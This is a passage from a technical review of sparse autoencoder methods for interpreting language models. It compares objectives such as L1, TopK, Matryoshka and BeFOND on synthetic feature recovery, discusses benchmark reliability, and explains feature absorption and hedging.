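A similar problem arises with nested concepts, such as "animal" and "bird". Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a tree-shaped code, which sends whether an animal is present and, only if so, whether it is a bird. If animals appear on 10% of inputs and half of them are birds, this takes 0.469 + 0.1 = 0.569 bits. Separate latents for birds and for all other animals take 0.573 bits and have an L0 of 0.10, against 0.15 for the tree. The tree is always at least as short, but for concepts this rare the saving is tiny, and the tree must be built into the SAE's encoder and decoder. In an ordinary SAE, a latent for all animals and a latent for birds take 0.755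 bits, compared with 0.573 if the "animal" latent doesn't fire on birds. Counting bits in an ordinary SAE can therefore favor a general latent that fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover, which is known as feature absorption.

### Two codes for one activation

A follow-up LessWrong post from the same project, *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* (2024), gives another reason to prefer description length. Its target is any SAE judged only by L0 and reconstruction error. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions f₁ and f₂ and a third direction

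f₃ = f₂ − αf₁

With α = 3, the activation f₁ + f₂ has two exact codes. The first sets the latents for f₁ and f₂ to 1. The second sets the latent for f₁ to 4 and the latent for f₃ to 1, since 4f₁ + (f₂ − 3f₁) = f₁ + f₂. (Rescaling f₃ to length one changes its coefficient but not the argument.) Both codes have two active latents and no error, so neither L0 nor the error distinguishes them, even though the labels of their active latents could give quite different explanations of the activation.

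Description length usually differs between the two codes. Suppose that when the latent for f₁ is active, its size is near 1 a quarter of the time and near 4 one time in 64. Sending the 1 then takes 2 bits, and sending the 4 takes 6. Other things being equal, the first code, which sends the 1, is shorter.

The argument is weaker against SAEs as people train them in practice. The L1 penalty of a Standard SAE breaks the tie, because the two codes have L1 norms of 2 and 5. According to the post, L1 could serve as a tie-breaker, but choosing it over some other measure of size would need a justification. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have no such penalty, so the two codes do tie in their loss. Even so, a trained encoder outputs only one code for each activation. The post's reply is that another encoder, trained for the same dictionary from a different random seed, might output the other code. Its advice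 is that people who use SAEs can probably go on treating the codes they have as the right ones.

The post also gives an example from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, three of which approximately satisfy the relation with α = 0.01. Going by the published labels, one code involves only symbols, while the other partly involves expressing inability. But with α that small, f₂ and f₃ should be almost the same direction. Either the approximation is loose, or two near-duplicate latents have unrelated labels, which would be a problem with the labelling more than with the choice of code.

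### Tolerance, precision and a penalty in the loss

One reader of the forum version asked whether the ranking of SAEs by description length might change with the tolerance for reconstruction error. A narrow SAE could have the shorter code when a rough reconstruction is enough, and a wide one when the tolerance is strict. Which SAE has the shortest description would then depend on the tolerance, and the principle gives no way to choose one. Ayonrinde expected such changes in ranking when all codes have the same precision, but had not tested for them rigorously. The reader suggested that one SAE could be used for coarse information and another for detail. Ayonrinde preferred a single SAE, perhaps with a hierarchy inside it.

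The same reader suggested giving latents different precisions, since some may only be on or off while the network uses fine gradations of others. Entropy already accounts for part of this, because a latent that takes only two values never needs more than one bit. But the rounding step was the same for every latent, and finding the best step for each would be a harder search.

A selection rule can only choose among the SAEs it is given, so if every candidate trained with the same objective misses a feature, the one with the shortest code will miss it too. Putting description length into the loss would let it shape the latents during training. But the entropy of rounded values has no useful gradient, a problem it shares with JumpReLU's threshold, so it needs a smooth substitute. Balogh compared a penalty of this kind with other objectives on a language model.

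The L1 penalty can serve as a crude measure of message length. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats SAE training as a compression problem that penalizes the summed size of the latents. This matches a count of bits if small activations are common and larger ones become exponentially rarer, because each extra unit of size then takes the same number of extra bits. The match fails for a latent that is usually near 4 when active. Sending a 4 would take few bits, but L1 would penalize it four times as much as a 1 and push it down.

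### What a short code can still miss

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) adopt the communication view and ask whether a short, accurate code also has latents that each stand for one concept. They measure length by L0 rather than in bits. In their simplified setting, concepts are either present or absent, their directions are at right angles, and each latent decodes to a fixed set of concepts.

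Choosing the code with the fewest bits can still favor a latent that merges two features. In the splitting example, features A and B appear together on 8% of inputs. Suppose an SAE has only two latents to represent A, B and a third, unrelated feature C. With one latent for B and one for C, the SAE misses A every time, and the average squared error is 0.10. With one merged latent for A and B and one for C, it is wrong only when A or B appears alone, and the error is 0.04. The merged latent also fires on 8% of inputs, compared with 10% for the latent for B, so L0 is lower. It takes fewer bits as well, 0.402 compared with 0.469.

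Mencattini and colleagues prove more generally that when the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, any SAE with unmixed latents that reconstructs at least as well must have a higher L0, by an amount that depends on how often concepts occur together in the data. The proof assumes that concept directions are at right angles, but they found the same trade-off without this assumption in TopK SAEs trained on artificial data with 20 concepts in 6 dimensions, where the directions cannot all be at right angles. They conclude that reducing the mixing without increasing error or L0 requires different training data. This follows in their toy model, but how much error or L0 would increase in a language model is unknown, since nobody can list the model's concepts.

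Ayonrinde and colleagues had also hoped that description length could reduce the need for expensive interpretability ratings. Mencattini and colleagues offer some reason to distrust one such rating, in which a language model explains and scores latents. Their theory suggests that an SAE with both a lower L0 and a lower error than another should tend to mix concepts more. Yet in 89% of such pairs of TopK SAEs for Gemma, that SAE had the higher automated score. This mismatch does not prove that the scores are wrong, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE for each level of cost and error, and the trained SAEs may be far from that.

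Among the blind spots that matter when inspecting a model, description length most directly addresses latents that memorise examples and needless splitting of independent features, but it does little for rare features. If the SAE leaves out a feature of size 1 that appears on one input in 10,000, the average squared error rises by only 0.0001. Leaving it out shortens the code as long as the total error stays within the tolerance. If there is room for one more latent, using it for a common combination of features the SAE already represents may save more bits than using it for a new, rare feature. Setting the tolerance by the network's predictions would better protect a rare feature with a large effect on the next token, but this measure is also averaged over inputs, so a feature that matters on one input in 10,000 still contributes little.

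Description length can also miss distinctions that barely change the code. In the clinical example, suppose the sentences with 3 doses and 8 doses activate the same latents, and the activations differ by less than one rounding step. The sender would then transmit the same message for both, and as long as the average error stayed within the tolerance, losing the distinction would not affect which SAE is chosen.

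## Tests with known features: which ones each objective finds

Researchers have no list of a language model's features, so they cannot count how many an SAE has found. Instead, they generate synthetic activations from features they already know. They draw random directions as features, decide how often each one appears, and add together the directions present on each input. They train an SAE on these sums alone, then compare its latents with the true features.

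Synthetic data in which every feature is a single direction and every activation is a sparse sum of features fit the assumptions of SAEs exactly, so they are easier than a real network's activations. A failure on these data is therefore more informative than a success.

### How to score recovery

For each true feature, Korznikov and colleagues find the latent whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to it. This can overrate an SAE that merges features. Suppose features A and B are at right angles, and an SAE has one latent halfway between them and another that points in an unrelated direction. The halfway latent is the nearest to both features, with a cosine of 0.71 to each, so the average is 0.71.

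Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair features and latents one to one, using the pairing with the highest total similarity. The halfway latent now counts for only one feature and the other gets a cosine of 0, so the average is 0.35.

One-to-one pairing is too strict when an SAE splits a concept across several latents. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) let a group of latents match a single attribute. They studied SAEs on vision models and used human-labelled attributes in place of known features. They also subtracted the score of an untrained SAE, because a larger dictionary contains more latents that match by chance. Wider SAEs matched the labels better, but their matched latents tended to respond less reliably when a single attribute of an image changed.

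Chance also raises cosine scores. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, so a random dictionary of that size would score about 0.15 rather than 0.

A direction score also leaves open whether the latent fires at the right times. F1 measures this by combining precision P (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall R (the share of the feature's appearances that it catches):

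F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a feature appears on 100 inputs and its latent fires on 120, of which 90 are correct, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.82. A latent can score high on cosine and still have a recall of 0, because Bal found latents that lie along a feature's line but never fire for it. In a deliberately poor TopK SAE, this happened with 3 of the 18 features that had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90.

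### L1 against TopK on a small network

Bal trained Standard and TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the toy network that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions, and counted a feature as recovered at a cosine of 0.90. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Objective | L0 | Reconstruction error | Share of features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
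| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |

With about four active latents, TopK recovered every feature in every run, and L1 recovered 77%. With eight or more, both did badly and neither was clearly better. The number of active latents affected recovery more here than the objective.

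The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error recovered the fewest features. Its error was about 1/34 that of the TopK SAE that recovered all of them. This makes sense because the activations have only eight dimensions, so eight suitably placed latents can rebuild any activation exactly, whether or not they match features. An input to this network contained only 1.6 features on average, so a code with 13 active latents could easily add up to the right activation without matching those features.

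### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues ran a larger test with 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and an average of 20 present per input. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the width and sparsity matched the data.

In the first version, every feature appeared equally often, on one input in 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three objectives recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, even though its rule is similar to TopK's. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on every input leaves training less room to settle on a different dictionary, but they did not test this.

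The second version had a long tail of rare features, as real data probably do. The most common feature appeared on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. Three of the four SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the features the SAEs found were common ones. Matryoshka found somewhat more features of middling frequency but missed some of the most common.

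Feature frequencies explain much of this. In that distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances, and the rarer half account for only 0.7%. An SAE that misses the rarer half therefore loses less than 1% of what the reconstruction term measures.

### Why rare features are slow to learn

Rare features have a second disadvantage, even when the SAE has a spare latent for each of them. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* that the decoder learns a feature more slowly the less often it appears.

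Take a feature with direction f that is present on a share p of inputs, and suppose its latent correctly outputs 1 each time. The latent's current direction is d. Inputs without the feature contribute nothing to the gradient, so averaged over all inputs it is proportional to

p(d − f)

A step of size η then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηp. With η = 0.1, the error for a feature present in 40% of inputs halves in 17 steps. For a feature present in one input in 2,000, this takes about 13,900 steps, or 800 times as many. Across the long-tailed frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the ratio would be about 20,000.

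Adam, which is used to train many SAEs, narrows this gap by rescaling its steps. But according to the analysis by Vafaii and colleagues, when frequencies follow a power law, the remaining ratio is at least the square root of the original. They propose the natural gradient instead, which in this example divides the update by p, so that common and rare features approach their directions at the same rate. The proof assumes that the codes stay fixed during the update and that the SAE's expected firing rates match the real ones. It therefore covers how fast a latent's direction improves once the latent fires on the right inputs, but not how the latent comes to fire on them.

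### 16,384 features with families and correlations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to be closer to a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common feature appears in 40% of inputs and the rarest in one in 2,000, and an average input has 34 features. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child can appear only with its parent and siblings never appear together, as "dog" and "bird" would be siblings under "animal". Some features also tend to appear together.

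They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, because an SAE on a language model probably has too few as well. They compared Standard, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs. A matching pursuit SAE finds the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left, so it needs no separate encoder.

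Matryoshka had the best directions and the best F1, which peaked near 0.88, but its reconstructions were poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly on every measure, with nearly the same F1 at an L0 of 20 or 25. Matching pursuit had the best reconstructions but recovered features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more by putting them in fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but its recovery got worse. They suggest that a more flexible search can use accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild an activation from latents that don't match its features.

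The ranking was stable when they varied the correlations and the depth of the trees. But when they made the size of each feature vary much more between inputs, the Standard SAE had the best directions, and they don't know why.

No SAE came close to the performance of supervised probes. Logistic regression probes, trained on the activations with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain enough information to detect these features almost perfectly. Raising L0 did not close the gap, because latents then detected more of their features' appearances but also fired more often when those features were absent.

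An F1 of 0.88 also leaves out most of the features, because it is an average over latents, each compared with its best-matching feature. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, an SAE could score 1.0 and still have no latent for three quarters of the features.

### Why Matryoshka comes first in one study and last in another

The two studies seem to disagree about which objective to use, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK with a fixed number per input. The real conflict is over Matryoshka, which beat JumpReLU and BatchTopK on SynthSAEBench and did no better than they did in *Sanity Checks*. The tests differ in several ways:

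| | *Sanity Checks* | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
| SAE width | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Rarest feature | about 3 inputs in a million | 1 input in 2,000 |
| Relations between features | none | trees and correlations |
| Direction score | nearest latent, for every feature | one-to-one, for 4,096 pairs |

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench data, which makes it possible to check the most obvious explanation. They report the average cosine between each true feature and its nearest latent:

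| Objective | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

In this run, the Matryoshka SAE ranked last on the same data where it had previously ranked first, so the data alone cannot explain the conflicting results. The remaining possible explanations are width, scoring and training, but this run changed more than one of these, so it cannot show which is responsible.

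The SAE's width is a strong candidate explanation. Korznikov and colleagues don't give it for this run, but the scores are too high for 4,096 latents if the average covers all 16,384 features. Each latent would have to match four features on average, and a direction's average cosine with four mutually perpendicular directions is at most 0.5. The features here are nearly perpendicular, so a score of 0.825 suggests a much wider SAE. Matryoshka's nested reconstructions may help mainly when an SAE is narrow and has to mix features or leave some out.

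The results also depend on the scoring method. One-to-one pairing counts only the 4,096 best pairs, so it is easy to overlook the tail. Direction scores can also improve when too many latents are active. Every objective in the table scored better with 100 active latents than with 20, although the true average is 34. An F1 score would have counted the extra firings as errors.

The training recipes also differed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested part of the Matryoshka SAE its own auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents, which improved its scores, especially at low L0. They also tuned JumpReLU for the benchmark, using a bandwidth of 1.0 instead of the 0.001 used in the language-model suites. Training a TopK and a Matryoshka SAE at both widths with the same recipe, and scoring them both ways, would settle most of this.

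TopK does not lead in every test either. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds of synthetic data in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 features active per input. In their simplest setting, with 3,072 equally common features, Standard and TopK SAEs both matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.98. With 9,216 features, the Standard SAE scored 0.78 and TopK scored 0.23. With 12,288, the Standard SAE scored 0.37 and TopK scored 0.18, barely better than random directions would.

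This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a hard limit on active latents generally leads to the true features. Crowding doesn't explain the result, since *Sanity Checks* used 32 features per dimension and this test used at most 16. The amount of training might explain it, since Choi and colleagues trained each SAE for five passes over a million activations, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 200 million. The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of TopK, L1 and Matryoshka by the share of features they find.

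### Better codes with the same L1 penalty

Choi and colleagues also found a method that recovered the directions and sizes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with long tails. It has no trained encoder. For each activation, an iterative algorithm searches for the code a that minimizes

½‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ‖a‖₁, with no negative entries in a

where W holds the dictionary directions. The method then refits the sizes of the active latents without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage, and only then updates the dictionary. A further term pushes apart latents that are nearly parallel and active on the same input.

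The sparsity term in a Standard SAE's objective is the L1 penalty, λ‖a‖₁. A good part of the poor performance attributed to the objective in these tests may come from the encoder, which must produce the whole code in one pass. Choi and colleagues checked this by freezing the dictionary of a trained Standard SAE and searching for better codes. With 3,072 features, the explained variance rose from 0.66 to 0.89, and the correlation between latent sizes and true sizes rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For the TopK SAE with 12,288 features, whose dictionary was bad, the correlation stayed at 0.02 even with better codes.

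Vafaii and colleagues give a reason why one pass is not enough. Most encoders detect a feature by measuring the activation along one fixed direction. If two features overlap, a reading of 0.5 might mean that the first is weakly present or that the second is strongly present, and which is correct depends on the rest of the activation. An encoder can choose a direction that avoids a few interfering features, but not thousands of them in a few hundred dimensions. The argument doesn't apply to TopK, because whether a TopK latent fires depends on all the others, which may partly explain TopK's advantage where it has one.

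BeFOND lets overlapping latents suppress one another over several rounds and updates the dictionary with the natural gradient. Its developers tested it on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for each feature. It beat BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka on recovering feature directions, on overall F1 and on F1 for the least frequent quarter of the features. Both parts of the method seem to matter. Without the suppression, recovery fell as features overlapped more, and versions with ordinary gradients recovered less even after more updates.

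On activations from a small language model, with a dictionary eight times wider than the activation, the method of Choi and colleagues took about nine times as long to train as TopK and about twenty times as long to encode a token. Their synthetic features were also independent of one another, unlike a language model's features.

### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

On a real network's activations, researchers have to rely on indirect tests, such as how well people or language models can label the latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE would do on these tests if part of it could not learn. They trained four versions of an SAE with about 74,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B: an ordinary one, one with decoder directions fixed at random values, one with encoder directions fixed at random values, and one whose decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity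 of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, the averages over three runs were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test measures how accurately a single latent can classify properties such as language or sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test, RAVEL, copies some latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and measures whether the model then places Paris in Japan without changing its other facts about Paris. In an automated interpretability test, the SAE with a nearly random decoder scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

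Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot certify that an SAE has found real features. That seems right, but the controls are less random than they sound. A latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any given feature, because a random direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly at right angles to that feature. This version could therefore learn a good deal. With a random decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent fires, and the probing and interpretability tests depend only on that.

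A random encoder is the stricter control for those two tests. It had the lowest probing score of the four, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Across all models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, even with only three runs each. Training improves these scores, but by much less than one would expect if they measured feature recovery.

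The TopK SAEs showed the same pattern, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. This doesn't follow, because if the tests barely distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one, they could also miss a real advantage of TopK.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Most comparisons of SAEs on language models use SAEBench, a suite that includes these probing, editing and interpretability tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. The spread of the scores gives the smallest difference between two single evaluations that is unlikely to be noise:

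| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL editing score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Spurious correlation removal deletes the latents linked to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much the bias falls. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents linked to one class and measures whether only that class's probe gets worse.

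A test with low noise can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their test scores with how well they recovered the true features. Scores from probing for single features with one latent had a correlation of 0.70 with the direction score. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 even though the direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so that test could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones.

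The two deletion tests did worse. At its usual setting of 10 latents, targeted probe perturbation had no correlation with the direction score. Spurious correlation removal scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE built from the true features. When it deleted 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score lower. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the tests deleted 500 latents. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

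Small changes to an objective are the hardest to judge. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and found that only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. When probing used one latent and five datasets, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs.

By these standards, BeFOND's lead on Gemma 2 2B is larger than the noise from repeating an evaluation. At the largest width, its probing accuracy with one latent on the 113 datasets was 0.789, compared with 0.774 for Matryoshka, and its RAVEL score was 0.827, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. The probing result is better evidence than the RAVEL score. Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features, because RAVEL needs a real language model, and a nearly random decoder did as well on it as a trained one.

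Another measure that needs no list of features is agreement between SAEs trained from different random seeds. Across the synthetic settings of Choi and colleagues, agreement between the runs' dictionaries correlated at 0.90 with true recovery, and agreement between their codes correlated at 0.99 with recovery of the true sizes. These results are encouraging, but the features in those settings appeared independently of one another. If two features usually appear together, every run might merge them into a single latent, and agreement would be high even though the SAEs had failed to separate the features.

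## Features that occur together: merged, absorbed and split latents

A language model's features seldom occur independently. Every elephant is an animal, and text about tax law is rarely also poetry. These patterns let an SAE lower its loss with latents that don't match the features but can look right on most inputs.

### A general latent with exceptions

Suppose 25% of inputs contain the feature "animal" and 5% contain "elephant", which never appears without "animal". Both features have size 1, and their directions are at right angles. An SAE with one latent for each has an average L0 of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

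If the elephant latent's direction becomes the sum of the two feature directions and the animal latent stops firing on elephants, the elephant latent alone reconstructs an elephant input exactly. The animal latent still reconstructs the other animals. The error is still zero, but L0 falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

Every common sparsity rule favours the second code. JumpReLU's penalty falls by λ on each elephant input, and a TopK SAE can use one more latent for something else. The L1 penalty also falls, as with the merged latent in Till's example. It keeps falling as the elephant latent takes over more of the animal direction, so gradient descent can reach the second code gradually.

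Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect "feature absorption". They reproduced it by training a Standard SAE with four latents on four synthetic features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When the second feature appeared only alongside the first, the first latent stopped firing on inputs with both, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of both features' directions. The other two latents stayed correct.

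Direction scores can miss this because the animal latent still points exactly along the animal feature, with a cosine of 1. Its recall of 0.8 and F1 of 0.89 look respectable, but they don't show that all the misses are elephants.

### "Starts with S", except "short"

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. They used a linear probe to find the "starts with S" direction. The "short" latent's cosine with that direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

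To check that the model used this contribution, they switched off latents one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct first letter fell. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before switching it off.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the width or the sparsity didn't eliminate it.

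Splitting is milder than absorption. For example, another Gemma Scope SAE had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". Both are easy to find and interpret, and together they cover the letter. To test for splitting, researchers usually train a probe on the best latents for a letter and check whether allowing one more latent raises F1 by over 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) also uses this test. To measure absorption, researchers count how often the main latents for a letter miss it while a more specific latent supplies the letter's direction.

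### Too few latents for the features

An SAE can absorb "animal" into "elephant" only if it has a latent for each. If it has one latent for both, it could use that latent to represent only the animal direction. The elephant direction would then be missing from 5% of reconstructions, giving an average squared error of 0.05.

But the error is lower if the latent points toward the average animal. One animal in five is an elephant, so the average is the animal direction plus 0.2 of the elephant direction. The squared error is then 0.8² on elephants and 0.2² on other animals, or 0.05 × 0.64 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.04 averaged over all inputs.

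| Code | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Two latents, one per feature | 0.30 | 0 |
| Two latents, with absorption | 0.25 | 0 |
| One latent, "animal" only | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| One latent, "animal" plus 0.2 "elephant" | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this mixing hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it, because the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as the pure one. When they trained a one-latent SAE on features with these frequencies, the latent's cosine with the rarer feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the common one. This ratio is a little more than 0.2, probably because the encoder also picks up the elephant direction, which makes the latent fire more strongly on elephants.

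Hedging can also occur when two features are correlated but neither implies the other. When the second feature was present on 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of those without it, an SAE with a single latent mixed the second feature into that latent under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. With those percentages swapped, the latent picked up a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent this. An SAE with a latent for each feature separated them correctly in both cases.

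A language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents, so some hedging seems unavoidable. To measure it, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training, alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent had been hedging, a new latent for the missing feature should remove that feature's component from the old one. So they measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions.

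On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer showed far more hedging than wider ones, but even the widest, with 65,536, showed some. In one case, a new latent for stylesheets in web pages removed the largest component from a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to stylesheets. Making an SAE narrower to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging.

### The wrong number of active latents

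Hedging can also happen in an SAE that has enough latents but is allowed to activate too few at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this on 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 features present per input. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with L0s of 5, 11 and 18.

At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 5, every latent mixed in correlated features, and the latents for common features were affected most. At 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. A low L0 also did more harm than a high one when L0 changed during training. An SAE that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully learned them.

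When L0 is too low, the wrong latents can achieve a lower loss than the correct ones. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. In a smaller test with five features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso initialized an SAE with the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of the true 2. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents for four features each took on a component of the fifth. This component was positive if the fifth feature tended to appear with the latent's own feature and negative if it tended not to. Similarly, a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature if the two tend not to appear together.

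Plots of reconstruction error against L0 are a standard way to compare SAEs. In this toy model, such a plot would show higher error for the correct SAE than for an incorrect one at every L0 under 11.

To find the right L0 without knowing the features, they suggest training SAEs at several values and computing

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the latents' directions. Latents that mix in the same features overlap more, so c should be lowest near the true L0. In the toy model, the minimum was at 11. JumpReLU SAEs showed the same pattern, and their L0 stayed close to 11 across a wide range of penalty weights.

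For BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Accuracy on more than 100 probing tasks peaked near the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, including those Google recommends for most tasks in Gemma Scope 2.

These results are better evidence that a very low L0 is harmful than that an L0 of 200 is correct. On one Gemma layer, c was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, so there may be no single right value for a whole SAE. In the first-letter tests on Gemma Scope SAEs, the cleanest first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 lower than 200, between 25 and 50 in the earlier layers and between 50 and 100 in the later ones.

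### 200 fits without recovery or merging

The explanation so far is that these errors lower the loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested how well such reasoning predicts what training finds. The experiment follows a protocol from MAIS, a research agenda that includes a proof that merging is optimal in a simplified case. That case has two features, one of which never appears without the other, and assumes the best possible code for every input. The optimal dictionary then has one latent for the general feature and one for the two combined, the same two directions as in the absorption example.

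Plascencia trained Standard SAEs on 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of up to eight features present per input. The full grid has 165 settings, which vary the width, the L1 weight and the share of features in parent–child pairs. Plascencia ran ten of them from 20 random starts each, for a total of 200 fits. A fit counted as recovery only if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. It counted as a merge only if a latent was very close to a combination of two features.

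None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merged latent. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between a typical feature and its nearest latent was only 0.47 to 0.73. In the best setting, 3.6% of features had a matching latent. The codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones.

At that density, 75 to 123 latents were active on an average input, more than the 64 dimensions of the activation. As with the denser codes in Bal's toy network, a low error is then little evidence that the latents match features. (Plascencia counted every activation above 10⁻⁸, so some of these may be negligible.)

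Doubling the training time raised the typical cosine in one setting only from 0.727 to 0.729. A faster optimizer made it possible to run all 165 settings, and another 3,300 fits also produced no recoveries or merges. A third of those fits had only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered 256 features.

The share of parent–child pairs made little difference. This is weak evidence about hierarchy, because child features in this protocol are also much rarer, appearing on one input in 1,024 instead of one in 32. The L1 weights were also small. Even the largest, 0.01, would shrink an isolated feature of size 1 by only 1%. Plascencia didn't test stronger penalties or other types of SAE, so the result may not extend to TopK, which would have ruled out such dense codes.

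An argument from the minimum of a loss can show which of two solutions has the lower loss, but not that training will reach either. The minimum in the MAIS proof may also differ from that of Plascencia's SAEs, because the proof covers two features and ideal codes, while the SAEs had 256 features and an encoder that computes each code in one pass. The results therefore show that the proof did not predict the outcome, but not that training missed the minimum of its own loss.

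Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in trained SAEs and traced its effect on a model's output, so the case for it doesn't depend on such a proof. The case that a low L0 causes mixing is also fairly strong, because an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from it during training.

### What nested reconstruction gains and costs

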